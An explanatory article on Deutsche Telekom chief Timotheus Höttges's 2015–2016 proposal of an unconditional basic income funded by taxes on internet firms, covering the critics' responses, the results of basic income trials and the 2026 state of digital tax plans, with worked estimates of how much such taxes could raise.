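# Timotheus Höttges's proposal of a basic income funded by digital firms

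## What did Timotheus Höttges propose in 2015 and 2016?

The German businessman Timotheus Höttges has been chief executive of Deutsche Telekom, Germany's largest telecommunications company, since 2014. At the end of 2015 he told the weekly *Die Zeit* that digitalization, meaning the spread of software, networks and AI through work and daily life, would change society so much that people would need a new kind of basic security. He suggested an unconditional basic income, a regular state payment to every resident with no test of need and no duty to work. He said taxes on the profits of large internet companies could pay for it. Höttges returned to the idea in talks and interviews over the following year but never developed it into a policy paper, so it has no monthly amount, tax rate or starting date.

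Höttges came to the subject as a manager. WordDisk's *Timotheus Höttges*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, lists a business degree from Cologne and a job at the Munich company VIAG from 1992. Deutsche Telekom is a large employer and sells the networks and cloud services that digitalization depends on. The company's report on its 2016 shareholders' meeting, *Let's take a more optimistic approach to digitization*, gives a workforce of about 225,200 and revenue of 69.2 billion euros for 2015, about 64 percent of it from outside Germany. Höttges (2025) told shareholders in April 2025 that the workforce was 200,000.

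### Basic income and the German benefit

The German term is *bedingungsloses Grundeinkommen*, or "unconditional basic income", and most of the disputes are about the word "unconditional". Kind and Ehrenberg-Silies (2016), in *Digitale Dividende*, a short paper for the German parliament's technology assessment office, define it as every citizen's claim to an income they can live on, regardless of origin or performance. They distinguish it from the negative income tax, which the economist Milton Friedman favoured. Under that scheme, the tax office makes up the difference when someone's income falls below a minimum. A basic income pays everybody the same fixed sum, whatever they earn.

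The idea of a basic income goes back to at least 1795, when Thomas Paine argued that people born without land deserved compensation. In the 1960s, Robert Theobald already wanted to offset the effects of automation. Kind and Ehrenberg-Silies include him in their history of the idea, so they are only roughly right to call its link with digitalization new.

In 2016, Germany had a means-tested benefit, paid only to people who showed that their income and savings were too low. Its official name was Arbeitslosengeld II, but most Germans called it Hartz IV. Liebermann (2006) compared it with a basic income in *Freiheit und Solidarität stärken*, a set of slides in favour of the latter. Arbeitslosengeld II was a legal entitlement, but the authorities checked need, demanded something in return and aimed to get the recipient back into work. A basic income would go to each citizen as an individual, from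 birth to death, without any check. Opponents describe the existing rules in much the same way. Schneider (2017), in *Das bedingungslose Grundeinkommen*, a paper hostile to the idea, noted that recipients who were able to work had to prove they were seriously looking for a job to keep the benefit.

Someone who lost an office job in 2016 first received unemployment insurance for a limited time. Grüne Berlin, the Green party's Berlin branch, complained in a discussion paper that a person with savings then got nothing until the savings were gone. The rules did exempt a modest amount. A basic income would have paid the same amount before and after the dismissal, regardless of the person's savings or how many job applications they had sent.

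In January 2023 a benefit called Bürgergeld, "citizen's money", replaced Arbeitslosengeld II. Shortly before, UNIversalis (2022), a Freiburg paper, published an interview that described the change as a small step towards unconditionality. According to the interview, the authorities had suspended asset checks in the crisis because they had no time to examine everyone's assets, and the new benefit was to drop some of the checks too. Bürgergeld was still means-tested, however, and the coalition that took office in 2025 agreed to replace it with something stricter. Germany has never had a payment like the one Höttges described.

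### The *Zeit* interview

Zeit Online reported the proposal on 29 December 2015, under a headline about the Telekom chief's support for an unconditional basic income. The Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), an international association that follows the debate, summarised the interview in English. According to BIEN, Höttges discussed the digital revolution's effects on the economy and society, and the need to offer people basic security. He said a basic income would provide that security, and taxes on the "gains and profits of big internet firms" could fund it.

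The headline was firmer than Höttges's remark. Zeit Online quoted him as saying that a basic income "could be a solution" for a society that would go through the whole technological change of digitalization, and he expressly ruled it out for today and tomorrow. BIEN likewise called it a long-term answer. Kind and Ehrenberg-Silies cited another phrase from the same article, that a basic income would secure the basis for a life in human dignity. So Höttges was recommending an idea for a future he thought likely, not asking the government of 2015 to legislate.

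The reported forecast about jobs is general, and BIEN's summary contains no number of lost jobs and no year by which they would go. The interview's title, roughly "The difference between human and computer will soon be gone", is a drastic prediction about machines, but it doesn't indicate how many people would be out of work. Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik (2017), a political monthly, later counted Höttges among those who had come round to a basic income because they expected digitalization to eliminate jobs, but this description doesn't indicate how many jobs he expected to be lost.

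BIEN wrote that Höttges repeated the stance in a second *Zeit* interview, published on 14 January 2016, but this was most likely the same interview as the first. The source list under that BIEN news item dates the interview, by Giovanni di Lorenzo, to 30 December 2015, while another BIEN item lists an interview by di Lorenzo with the same title under 14 January. Zeit Online had already previewed the interview in a news story on 29 December. The January text is therefore poor evidence that Höttges thought the matter over for two weeks and then reaffirmed his view.

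### The talk at the Robert Bosch Stiftung

Höttges made his next statement to about 70 guests at a "Talk in the Park", the last of three events on the digital revolution that the Robert Bosch Stiftung, a large charitable foundation, held at its Bosch House Heidehof. The foundation's February 2016 report, *The Networked World*, paraphrases most of the talk, so his exact wording on basic income is missing here too.

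Höttges was more optimistic about work than the *Zeit* title suggests. He said that digitalization could threaten many kinds of job, because computers had long been able to perform mental as well as physical tasks. But he also said that new kinds of job were appearing while others vanished, and that future work would be more fulfilling and humane. The slogan of the evening was "Digitization is good!", aimed at what Höttges saw as a German habit of distrusting technology.

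Höttges then advised companies to make working hours more flexible, and schools to teach mathematics, science and programming and train pupils to learn on their own. He said politicians should remove unnecessary regulation and push on with European integration, because the ability to compete would depend on a single digital market. He raised basic income only when he turned to the fears of people facing this future. He suggested that new systems of social security were needed, and saw an unconditional basic income, paid for by taxing profits, "as a possibility". According to the foundation, this started a discussion with the audience.

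The foundation's report differs from the *Zeit* version in two details. Höttges's commitment is weaker, since he calls for new social security systems and basic income is only one candidate. The report also refers to "taxing profits" without mentioning internet companies, which determines whether Telekom itself would pay. Perhaps the foundation's writer shortened the phrase. The report doesn't include a date.

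### The digital responsibility campaign

At the beginning of 2016, Deutsche Telekom launched an initiative on "digital responsibility" under the slogan "Are we stumbling blindly into digitization?" Höttges opened it in January with an essay, *Primal fear of all things digital*. In it he asked who wins and who loses from digitalization, and wrote that business has an obligation to see that progress does as little harm as possible. He also promised a year of contributions from experts and Telekom's board on questions such as whether robots should care for us and whether electronic brains make better bosses.

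The text does not mention basic income, which is a little surprising because it came at most a few weeks after the *Zeit* interview and directly raises the question of losers. Höttges instead proposed discussion, saying that no single company or government could decree what digital responsibility meant and that society had to develop it together. He took the same line at the 2016 shareholders' meeting, where he called digitalization "the greatest gift" and conceded that Telekom did "not have all the answers". The company's report on that meeting does not mention basic income either.

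Deutsche Telekom later credited the campaign with the idea. Its question-and-answer page, *Are we stumbling blindly into digitization?*, cites the chief executive's comments on basic income in *Die Zeit* as an example of how the campaign prompted new thinking. The page dates those comments to December 2016, apparently a mistake for December 2015, in which case they came before the campaign existed. Asked on the same page whether it was signalling its willingness to take responsibility for the digital revolution, the company answered "Not at all" and repeated that it wanted a dialogue.

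The dialogue included people who disagreed with Höttges. Telekom's communications team asked several guests about basic income, among them the American writer Jeremy Rifkin, author of *The End of Work*. Kind and Ehrenberg-Silies list Rifkin as a prominent advocate, but in Deutsche Telekom's undated *Interview with Jeremy Rifkin* he said, "We are not just going to pay people to do nothing." He took credit for having recommended a guaranteed income in 1995 but denied ever meaning one without a contribution in return. Rifkin expected a highly automated economy by 2040 to 2050, after two generations of plentiful work building the infrastructure for it. He said people displaced by automation would move into care, education, culture and other non-profit work, and the working week might shrink to 25 hours by 2040.

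Notker Wolf, a Benedictine abbot, was sceptical on other grounds. In Deutsche Telekom's *Video interview with Notker Wolf*, also undated, he welcomed machines that take over routine labour and trusted people to invent new jobs. But he objected to an unconditional income because "Humankind tends to be somewhat lazy." He still wanted the state to make those who have share with those who have not. Both guests accepted that machines would take over much existing work but rejected a payment without conditions. Telekom published the objections without a reply from Höttges.

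### Leukert and Kaeser

Höttges was one of several German executives who supported some form of basic income in these months, and Götz Werner, founder of the drugstore chain dm, had argued for one years earlier. The closest parallel is Bernd Leukert, an executive board member at the software company SAP. According to a conference biography from SAP, he had held that post since May 2014 and also sat on the steering committee of Industrie 4.0, the German government's programme for networked manufacturing. *The impact will be massive* (Fajzullin, 2016) is an interview with Leukert for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle, held at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2016, about how the fourth industrial revolution would improve everybody's lives. The next day the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* printed an interview in which he recommended a basic income.

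According to BIEN's summary, Leukert feared a split between a well-paid minority and a majority whose wages were threatened by digitalization, and thought a basic income could keep society from falling apart. Both he and Höttges were speaking of the long term, but Leukert named no source of funding. Höttges's proposal had little detail, but its tax on internet companies made it distinctive.

In June 2016, 76.9 percent of Swiss voters rejected a basic income of 2,500 francs a month for each adult. German managers remained interested in the idea. On 20 November the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported from its economic summit in Berlin that Joe Kaeser, chief executive of the engineering group Siemens, was calling for a basic income to protect workers whom AI and automation would displace. IG Metall's *Archiv der Meldungen* (2016) quoted him as saying that some people would inevitably fall by the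 wayside because they could no longer keep up with the speed of the world.

Many readers mistook this for support for an unconditional payment. BIEN reported that on 22 November the Siemens press office announced on Twitter that Kaeser was not demanding an unconditional basic income. In his view, the state should cushion the people whom technology hurt, but it could attach conditions. The next day, the metalworkers' union IG Metall still presented his remark as being about an unconditional basic income on its news site for Siemens staff. If the payment can be conditional, Kaeser's position differs little in principle from the means-tested benefit that Germany already had. Höttges, by contrast, again defended an unconditional basic income in an interview with the business daily *Handelsblatt* on 20 December 2016, which BIEN also summarised.

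Thomas Sattelberger, a former colleague of Höttges on Telekom's management board, wrote one of the sharpest replies. In a February 2017 column in *manager magazin*, he told top managers to stop holding forth about basic income, which he called opium for all (Sattelberger 2017). He complained that the heads of German companies "from Siemens via Telekom to SAP" had not said how much it would cost or who would pay. The complaint is true of Leukert on both counts, judging by BIEN's report of his interview. It is only partly true of Höttges, who had said who should pay but gave no figure for the payment or the tax.

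## Why did Höttges think digitalization called for a basic income?

Höttges argued mainly that people would be between jobs more often and that the German benefit system handled this badly. He explained his reasoning most fully in the *Handelsblatt* interview of 20 December 2016. BIEN summarised the interview in English and reproduced a few sentences of the German, and Futurism's *CEO Argues Universal Basic Income Is Necessary for Social Stability* (2017) quotes it at greater length in translation.

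According to BIEN, Höttges expected digitalization to cost jobs, including at Telekom, and to increase the demand for specialised skills. When the interviewer asked why he supported an unconditional basic income, he said that more of the remaining jobs would be projects with an end date and fewer would be permanent and full-time. People would therefore go through phases in which they had no work, retrained, or worked only part-time for a company, and the welfare state would have to support them through those phases. He asked why the state shouldn't replace its complicated system of support with an unconditional basic income.

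A software tester, for example, might finish a project, spend four months on a course and then take a part-time contract. Under the benefit rules of 2016, the tester might have to report each change of income, whereas basic income payments would continue automatically.

Höttges's argument is weakest where it moves from interrupted careers to a basic income. A government could also lengthen unemployment insurance or pay for training leave. If the problem is complexity, it could simplify the rules and keep means testing, which would be a much smaller change than a basic income. Two months later, Sattelberger suggested a reform of this kind that would merge basic security, housing benefit, the child supplement and tax allowances, and detach health and care insurance from the job.

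Thomas Straubhaar, an economist in Hamburg, also wanted to drop the conditions, and explained why in a 2018 essay for a Roman Herzog Institut booklet. The same booklet carried the case against, by Georg Cremer, an economist and former secretary-general of the charity Caritas in Germany. Straubhaar argued that nobody knows how digitalization will change working life, so a state that attaches conditions to its help may push people the wrong way. An employment office might press a redundant cashier to apply for other cashier jobs just as supermarkets are abolishing them. This is a better argument for unconditionality than any that BIEN or Futurism reported from Höttges. However, an office can still ask people to look for work without knowing which job is right for them.

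### Dignity, enterprise and unpaid care

Höttges's other reasons had less to do with computers. He disliked a welfare state in which, in Futurism's translation, "I have to ask for help even if I've worked throughout my whole life." He said a basic income would promise more dignity and might strengthen entrepreneurship, presumably because a guaranteed minimum makes starting a business less risky. He also thought it would encourage respect for people who choose unpaid work, such as caring for ailing parents. Earlier in the interview, he had argued that revenue no longer measures productivity well when people create and share information for free, as they do on Wikipedia.

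These arguments don't depend on job losses. Claimants have to ask for help even in a boom, and ailing parents need someone to look after them whatever software can do. The argument about interrupted careers requires only that people change jobs often, which can happen while total employment is rising. Mass displacement matters for the warning at the end of Futurism's article, where Höttges described the alternative as "an era of radicalization, fanaticism, and terrorism". That seems unlikely if most displaced people soon find other work.

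Job displacement also explains the timing of Höttges's proposal. A year earlier, he had ruled out a basic income for the present in *Die Zeit*. Concern for dignity would have given him no reason to wait, so he probably put more weight on future job losses than his list of reasons suggests. He was less sure of the solution than of the problem, and according to Futurism, he said he didn't really know whether a basic income would turn out to be the right idea.

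### Job losses since 2016

Large estimates of potential job losses were circulating when Höttges gave these interviews. An undated Deutsche Telekom web page about robots repeated estimates that robots could replace 47 percent of the workforce in the United States and that 18 million jobs in Germany could become redundant. Such estimates count the jobs that machines might take over but leave out new jobs, which the page also predicted.

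In October 2026 the IAB, the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency, published a study of AI's effect on employment so far. Ketheeswaran (2026), in *KI als Jobkiller für Berufseinsteiger?*, reported that new data showed no general fall in employment from AI, but a small and growing negative effect among younger people. The broadcaster ntv, in *Studie liefert Hinweise auf erschwerten Berufseinstieg durch KI* (2026), called it a warning signal for the young.

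Mass displacement of workers had therefore not reached Germany by autumn 2026. This doesn't refute Höttges, since he never said when it would happen, and the effect is still growing, which makes the next ten years hard to predict. The difficulties of people looking for their first job even support his argument about the benefit system. A graduate who never gets a first job has usually paid too little into unemployment insurance to claim benefits.

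Sattelberger predicted in February 2017 that over the next decade Germany, unlike the United States, would lose more jobs to its shrinking workforce than to robots. He thought this gave the country ten years to move people out of routine tasks and into more skilled work in technology, education, health and management. In his view there was more than enough work, and the problem was underqualified people. That decade is nearly over, and the IAB's finding fits his prediction, although it doesn't compare job losses from the two causes.

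The best reply to Sattelberger is that a national total doesn't help the person who loses a job. A 55-year-old bank clerk can't move into a nursing job the next month, and Höttges wanted to cover the months between jobs. Straubhaar even counted ageing as a reason for reform, because German social insurance depends on contributions from wages and fewer people will be earning wages.

A basic income that leads people to work less does more harm when the workforce is shrinking. Korbinian von Blanckenburg, another economist in the Roman Herzog Institut's booklet, thought that people whose jobs survived digitalization would probably cut their hours, leaving work for those who had lost their jobs. That would help if there were too little work to go round, but if Sattelberger is right, it would leave more jobs unfilled.

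### A "society of loafers"?

Höttges admitted to *Handelsblatt* that some people might take the money and contribute nothing. But he denied that a basic income would create a "society of loafers" (BIEN's translation), because people define themselves by what they do. In another *Handelsblatt* interview, undated but apparently also from 2016, he mentioned young Silicon Valley founders who had sold a company and kept working even though they never needed to earn again. Deutsche Telekom's *We're constantly being manipulated* reproduces the passage, in which he was defending Silicon Valley's motives rather than discussing welfare.

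Founders are not typical of the workforce. Sattelberger cited the economist Clemens Fuest, who had said that the picture of people working mainly to be creative and fulfil themselves belonged to a debate among the elite. Cremer took up an example from Götz Werner, the dm founder with whom Höttges had discussed basic income. In it, a cashier takes home 1,580 euros a month. If she received a basic income of 1,500 euros and her wage fell by the same amount, she would be working for 80 euros. Werner said that she could then stay at home and leave the job to someone who enjoyed it. Cremer objected that this assumes people will cooperate almost regardless of what they earn. He agreed that work gives life meaning, but said that it is also toil and that most people do it partly for the money.

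The wage cut is Werner's assumption, however, and the incentives are different without it. Straubhaar pointed out that people who moved from benefits into a job sometimes kept only 10 to 20 cents of each euro earned, because the state withdrew support while charging social contributions. Under the 50 percent flat tax in his example, they would keep 50 cents, so a poor claimant would have more reason to take a job than in 2016. Cremer accepted this for people on benefits, but noted that most middle and higher earners would pay more than before. He expected some of them to turn to undeclared work.

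Two trials give some evidence on working hours. The German *Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen* paid 122 people 1,200 euros a month from June 2021 to May 2024. About 140,000 private donors funded it, according to the Basic Income Pilot Project's magazine. Recipients were 21 to 40 years old, lived alone and had between 1,100 and 2,600 euros a month after tax. The German Institute for Economic Research (DIW) compared them with about 1,580 similar people who received no basic income. According to a summary of the 2025 results by FRIBIS, a basic income institute at the University of Freiburg, recipients kept working an average of 40 hours a week, the same as the comparison group, and employment rates were almost identical. Recipients also changed jobs more often and did more further training, as one would expect from Höttges's argument.

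The American trial was larger and did find a drop in work. OpenResearch, a nonprofit that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman helped to fund, gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois 1,000 dollars a month for three years. Another 2,000 people got 50 dollars a month. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes, Bartik and colleagues, 2024) found that the larger payment reduced work by about 1.3 hours a week and labour market participation by two percentage points. The payment had no clear effect on education or training overall. The German trial had only 122 recipients, so it could easily have missed a drop in hours of that size.

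The results don't suggest a society of loafers, but neither trial could have produced one. The recipients knew that the money would stop after three years, which gave them a good reason not to give up a career, though the deadline could also have encouraged them to take a break while the payments lasted. Nobody raised their taxes to fund the payment, no employer cut their wages because of it, and everyone around them kept the old rules and habits. A permanent payment to the whole country would change all of these at once.

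The trials also didn't target people who had lost their jobs to software, the group Höttges had in mind. Finland came somewhat closer in 2017 and 2018, when it paid 560 euros a month to 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people, but again only for a limited time. Werner responded to such doubts by saying that a country could always go back to the old system. Cremer called this naive, because people who had planned their lives around the payment would fight to keep it.

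### Which benefits would go?

Höttges wanted to replace a "complex system of support" but, in BIEN's account, didn't say which programmes it included. The effects of a basic income depend heavily on which programmes it replaces. Straubhaar's model replaces nearly all of them, including state pensions and unemployment insurance. Cremer replied that workers who lost their jobs would then drop to the basic amount at once, whereas unemployment insurance protects part of their old standard of living for a while. He thought people might fear unemployment more. Germany would also lose its public programmes for retraining and for catching up on missed qualifications if their budget went into the basic income.

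Cremer calculated that a single person with no other income would spend about 260 euros of a 1,000-euro monthly basic income on health insurance. On the national average, this would leave them with slightly less than under Arbeitslosengeld II. In Munich, where rents are high, the shortfall would be around 190 euros. Straubhaar had already addressed part of this problem by leaving the amount to politicians and suggesting a higher payment or state vouchers to cover health insurance. He offered less to the newly unemployed, the people Höttges's argument is about.

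Trade unionists worried that the payment would become a way of giving up on people. In Basic Income Pilot Project's *We need to stop competing with machines and start complementing them* (2020), the interviewer asked the venture capitalist Albert Wenger about the union leader Reiner Hoffmann's charge that a basic income was a "severance payment". Wenger replied that people should stop competing with machines and do the work we would rather have done by people, such as giving concerts or cooking for others. He said they do such work best when they do it voluntarily, and that only a basic income makes this possible. He had argued earlier that workers with a basic income could say no and negotiate better conditions. That is true of workers whom employers need, such as a nurse or an electrician, but less true of somebody whose skills nobody wants any more, who would still need retraining.

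Höttges could answer most of Cremer's objections by keeping social insurance and replacing only the means-tested benefits. The basic income could then draw on far fewer existing budgets, so the new tax would have to raise correspondingly more.

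## Could taxes on digital companies pay for a basic income?

The profits of the large internet companies at 2025 levels could pay for only a small part of a German basic income. The exact share depends on which companies would pay, and reports of Höttges's remarks differ on this.

BIEN's summary of the *Zeit* interview gives the narrowest version of the proposal, a tax on big internet firms. The Robert Bosch Stiftung's report of the talk does not specify whose profits the state would tax. In the *Handelsblatt* interview of December 2016, according to BIEN, Höttges answered a question about funding by saying that a basic income belonged in a wider package of reforms, including tax reform. He said the state must tax corporate profits and redistribute them as a matter of justice, fairness and solidarity.

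These versions would tax very different companies and sums. The first would apply to a small group of firms, most of them American, while the last would apply to carmakers, banks and Telekom itself. The last version could raise far more, but it would amount to an increase in the profit tax that German companies already pay and would have little to do with the internet. Höttges may have changed his mind during 2016, or he may have meant the broad version all along. None of the three reports includes a tax rate, a payment level or a collecting authority, so any test of the idea has to take its figures from elsewhere.

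### What the payment would cost

The most detailed German estimate is in *Simulationsanalysen zur Finanzierbarkeit des bedingungslosen Grundeinkommens* (Bach and Hamburg 2023), a study by the economic institute DIW. The association Mein Grundeinkommen commissioned the study and set the amounts at 1,200 euros a month for each adult and 600 for each child. Based on the 2022 population of 69.8 million adults and 13.8 million children, the gross cost (the total paid out) is 1,105 billion euros a year.

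The payment would replace means-tested benefits, child benefit and student grants worth 106 billion, leaving about 1,000 billion to be funded, or 26 percent of Germany's economic output in 2022. The full net cost is lower, because some tax breaks would end too. Bach and Hamburg count those as extra income tax, so they don't give a separate figure.

Their funding package relies mostly on income tax. Everyone would pay a flat 50 percent from the first euro earned, with few deductions, which would raise about 700 billion euros more than the present income tax. A much higher carbon price and the end of most reduced VAT rates would add 63 billion. People with more money would also spend more and so pay more VAT. The state would still be short of just under 200 billion a year. Raising the flat tax to 60.5 percent could close the gap, and just over two thirds of the population would still be better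 off. The model favours the proposal by assuming that nobody would work less or evade more tax as a result.

Bach and Hamburg list other measures that could fill the gap, worth up to 195 billion together. Better taxation of international companies accounts for 10 billion of this.

### A worked example

Germany has 83.6 million residents, so one billion euros a year comes to almost exactly one euro per resident per month. The DIW payment averages about 1,100 euros per resident per month, since children get half the adult amount.

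Trautvetter, Jirmann and Alka (2026), in *Jahrbuch Steuergerechtigkeit 2026*, put the worldwide profits of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft at just under 520 billion euros for 2025. If Germany could take all of it, leaving nothing for shareholders or any other country, it would have about half of the 1,000 billion euros it needs for a basic income. Fair Tax Foundation's *The Silicon Six and their widening $300bn global tax gap* (2026) puts the figure for the same five companies plus Netflix at 680 billion dollars, or roughly 600 billion euros, which still isn't enough.

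Germany could tax only the part earned in Germany. Trautvetter and his co-authors, who work for a network that campaigns for higher taxes on large companies, estimate this at about 20 billion euros, based on Germany's share of the firms' revenue and staff. They calculate that the five firms paid 3.2 percent tax on it, while the normal German rate is about 30 percent. The normal rate would bring in about 6 billion euros.

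A digital levy, by contrast, is charged on the revenue that online companies earn in a country, whether or not they book a profit there. The yearbook doesn't give the five firms' German revenue, but the Fair Tax Foundation's ten-year totals show that they made about 25 dollars of profit on every 100 dollars of revenue. If the same margin holds in Germany, a profit of 20 billion euros implies revenue of about 80 billion. A 10 percent levy would then raise 8 billion euros a year, assuming it covers all of that revenue, the companies sell as much as before and their other taxes stay the same.

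| Source of money | Billion euros a year | Euros per resident per month |
|---|---|---|
| Gross cost of the DIW payment, for comparison | 1,105 | 1,101 |
| All worldwide profits of the five firms | 520 | 518 |
| All their profits from Germany | 20 | 20 |
| 30 percent tax on those German profits | 6 | 6 |
| 10 percent levy on all their German revenue | 8 | 8 |

The revenue estimate of 80 billion euros is rough. The five firms probably have fewer staff in Germany than their sales would suggest, which would make the profit estimate too low, and therefore the revenue estimate too. Doubling the revenue would give each resident 16 euros a month. Real levies, however, cover only certain services. The EU plan described below would tax revenue from such services at 3 percent and is expected to raise 5 billion euros, which implies taxable revenue of about 167 billion across the EU for all large companies.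 If a quarter of that is German, roughly in line with Germany's share of the EU economy, a 10 percent levy would yield about 4 euros per resident per month.

The broad version from *Handelsblatt* would raise more. Trautvetter and colleagues propose an extra 50 percent tax on the excess profits of the world's 200 or so largest and most profitable companies, in any industry, and expect it to bring Germany 20 to 30 billion euros a year. That would be a lot of money for the treasury, but it comes to 20 to 30 euros a month for each resident, which is not enough to live on.

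### Profits booked abroad

Germany collects so little from these companies partly because a firm owes profit tax where it has offices, factories and staff, and an online firm can sell to Germans while having few of these in Germany. Suppose a bakery in Cologne buys search advertisements. Its contract may be with an Irish subsidiary, which books the payment, while the German subsidiary receives a modest fee for marketing. Germany can tax the profit on that fee, but it can't simply tax the Irish profit as well, because international agreements are meant to prevent the same profit from being taxed twice.

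Apple and Microsoft declared around 90 percent of their EU taxes in Ireland in 2025, according to *While Germany waits, big tech's tax gap grows* (Turki, 2026). Ireland's tax rates have historically been less than half of Germany's. Companies can also shift profit to a country by moving the rights to their software or brands there. The Fair Tax Foundation reports that Meta earns 63 percent of its revenue but books only 7 percent of its profit outside the United States. It also reports that the American tax authority is claiming 15.9 billion dollars from Meta over rights transferred to Ireland.

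How much Germany loses is disputed. In the German parliament's finance committee, the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) said nobody had proved that billions in untaxed profits were flowing to the United States, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Finanzausschusses* (2026). The 3.2 percent figure depends on how much profit one assigns to Germany, and there is no agreed way of doing that. Even so, the loss would have to be many times larger than estimated to contribute much to a basic income.

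A digital levy avoids the problem because companies can move profits more easily than they can hide where their customers live. Its drawback is that it taxes companies at the same rate whatever their profit margins. Over the past ten years, Amazon made about 7 dollars of profit on each 100 dollars of revenue and Meta about 39. A 10 percent levy on all revenue would take more than Amazon's whole profit and about a quarter of Meta's. Most plans soften this by taxing Amazon's marketplace fees but not the goods it sells itself. A levy still differs from the profit tax that Höttges described.

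### The state of the tax talks in late 2026

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, led the main attempt to fix this. In 2021, more than 100 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15 percent and on giving countries with many customers a larger right to tax the biggest companies. The minimum tax has applied across the EU since 2024. The plan for larger taxing rights failed in 2025 because of American resistance, according to Trautvetter and colleagues, and the United States also won an exemption from much of the minimum tax. TaxWatch's *A blank cheque?* roughly estimates that the exemption could save American multinationals 40.5 billion dollars a year in top-up taxes.

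Talks continue at the OECD and the United Nations. Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy* reported that by the end of October 2026, the participating countries had asked the OECD for a plan to continue the work. The United Nations is negotiating its own tax convention. Eurodad's *UN Tax Convention negotiations* (2026) reported in September that formal drafts of three binding agreements had been released, with about a year left before the deadline.

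The EU is moving faster than either, though its plan grew out of a budget dispute. In November 2026 António Costa, president of the European Council, included a digital tax in a compromise on the EU's next long-term budget. Rhein-Zeitung's *Neue EU-Digitalsteuer soll Streit um Haushalt entschärfen* (2026) reported that the tax was expected to raise about 5 billion euros a year. Rudl's *In welche Richtung die Digitalsteuer gehen kann* (2026) reported that companies would pay 3 percent of their net revenue from online advertising, marketplaces and other intermediary services, and the sale of user data. The tax would apply to companies with revenue of at least 750 million euros worldwide and 50 million in the EU.

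The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, then broke off the budget summit and left Brussels early because he wanted deeper cuts. Germany had reportedly become more open to the tax after helping to block it for years. The proposal calls for the EU institutions to agree on a directive in 2027 if possible. The revenue would go into the EU budget, so it could not fund a German basic income unless governments changed the plan.

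Germany's own levy is less advanced. In its 2025 agreement, the coalition promised only to examine one, and the culture minister, Wolfram Weimer, suggested a rate of about 10 percent. He promised a key-points paper for late 2025, but Turki noted in November 2026 that it had still not appeared. Here too, the proceeds already have an intended use, since the coalition wants them for German media.

In June 2026 the finance committee rejected a motion by the Greens for a 10 percent tax on German digital revenue. The CDU/CSU argued that the constitution doesn't allow parliament to invent new kinds of tax and that EU law rules out a second general sales tax alongside VAT. It also asked whether the companies would pass the cost on to customers. The far-right AfD warned of retaliation against German exports. The Social Democrats sympathised with the aim but wanted a better targeted and internationally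 coordinated tax. France, Italy, Spain and Austria already have such taxes or levies, so the legal obstacles can be overcome in at least some EU countries, although the German constitution may still prevent such a tax in Germany.

The industry dislikes the idea too. In *Digitalsteuer belastet Europas Wettbewerbsfähigkeit* (2026), the managing director of the digital association Bitkom called the EU tax the wrong approach. *Positionspapier zur Einführung einer Digitalabgabe* (2026), from BVDW, another digital association, favours taxing profits through an OECD agreement. A profit tax is closer to Höttges's wording than the levy is, but the OECD route has just failed.

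In current German politics, the idea closest to Höttges's proposal came from the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger. In October 2026 he wanted to tax revenue from AI and use the money to pay for changes in the labour market, according to *Digitalminister will KI-Umsätze besteuern* (2026). Within weeks the tax had become a long-term option, and Wildberger said that AI first had to come into use, according to *Wildberger bremst Debatte um KI-Abgabe* (2026).

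### Could AI make the profits large enough?

Höttges ruled out a basic income for the present, so a defender could say that his proposal shouldn't be judged by the profits of 2025. If AI takes over a large share of work, the companies that own the AI might earn many times what they earn now. The reports of Höttges's remarks in 2015 and 2016 don't contain this argument, but it fits his remarks well.

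To raise 1,000 billion euros at Germany's normal tax rate of about 30 percent, the five firms would need taxable German profits of about 3,300 billion. That is around 167 times the present estimate and nearly nine tenths of Germany's GDP in 2022. If the DIW's income tax and other measures raised most of the money and the digital companies paid only the missing 200 billion, the companies would need German profits of about 670 billion, or 33 times as much as now. At a tax rate of 50 percent, they would need 20 times as much as now.

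Trautvetter and colleagues found that the five companies' profits had tripled since 2015. At that pace, a 33-fold increase would take about 32 years. But the Fair Tax Foundation reports that the combined profits of the six companies it covers rose by 29.4 percent in 2025. If the German part of those profits grew that fast every year, the same increase would take only 14 years. Few companies have kept up such growth from so large a base, but given how quickly AI is improving, it would be rash to rule it out.

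Relying on it poses two problems. The DIW package draws over 1,000 billion euros from a tax on people's incomes, mostly wages and pensions. If AI profits grow because companies stop paying wages, that revenue shrinks as the new revenue arrives, and the gap to fill grows beyond 200 billion. Larger profits also don't always bring in more tax. In 2025, the year of that 29.4 percent rise, the six companies' cash tax fell to 12.3 percent of profits, the lowest in a decade. Turki attributes part of the fall in recent years to generous American write-offs for investment in data centres, so for now the AI boom is lowering the companies' tax rate.

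The gains also might not go to internet companies. An insurer that replaces half its claims staff with software may keep most of the savings, or competition may force it to pass them on to customers through lower prices. A tax on internet firms would raise nothing from these savings in either case. The *Handelsblatt* version, which taxes corporate profits in general, would at least tax what the insurer keeps, so it suits the future Höttges expected better.

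### Werner's consumption tax

Götz Werner wanted to fund a basic income with a tax on consumption, which buyers pay as part of the price. Such a tax is much harder for companies to escape by moving profits. When someone in Cologne buys a phone or a film, Germany can tax the sale even if the seller books its profit in Dublin or California.

VAT also has a far larger tax base. Trautvetter and colleagues estimate that one extra percentage point of VAT raises about 15 billion euros, nearly twice the yield of the 10 percent digital levy in the example above. But Germany would have to add about 67 points to its standard rate of 19 percent to fund the whole 1,000 billion euros this way, even if people kept buying as much as before.

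Bach and Hamburg tested a more moderate mixture that kept the 50 percent income tax and closed the remaining gap with VAT, raising the standard rate to 35 percent and the reduced rate to 23 percent. Prices of taxed goods would rise by a little over 14 percent, so the state would have to increase the basic income to preserve its purchasing power. The poorest tenth of the population would still gain 52 percent in income on average, compared with 63 percent if income tax closed the gap.

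Höttges would tax the companies that profit from digitalization, while Werner would tax everyone's purchases, including those of people who have just lost their jobs. Werner's tax could actually raise the money. The difference in who pays would narrow, however, if the CDU/CSU is right that companies would pass a digital tax on to their customers.

### Telekom's interest

Deutsche Telekom competes and bargains with the firms that Höttges wanted to tax. It has sought payments from large online companies for the traffic they send through its network, and a special tax on their profits would weaken them in that dispute.

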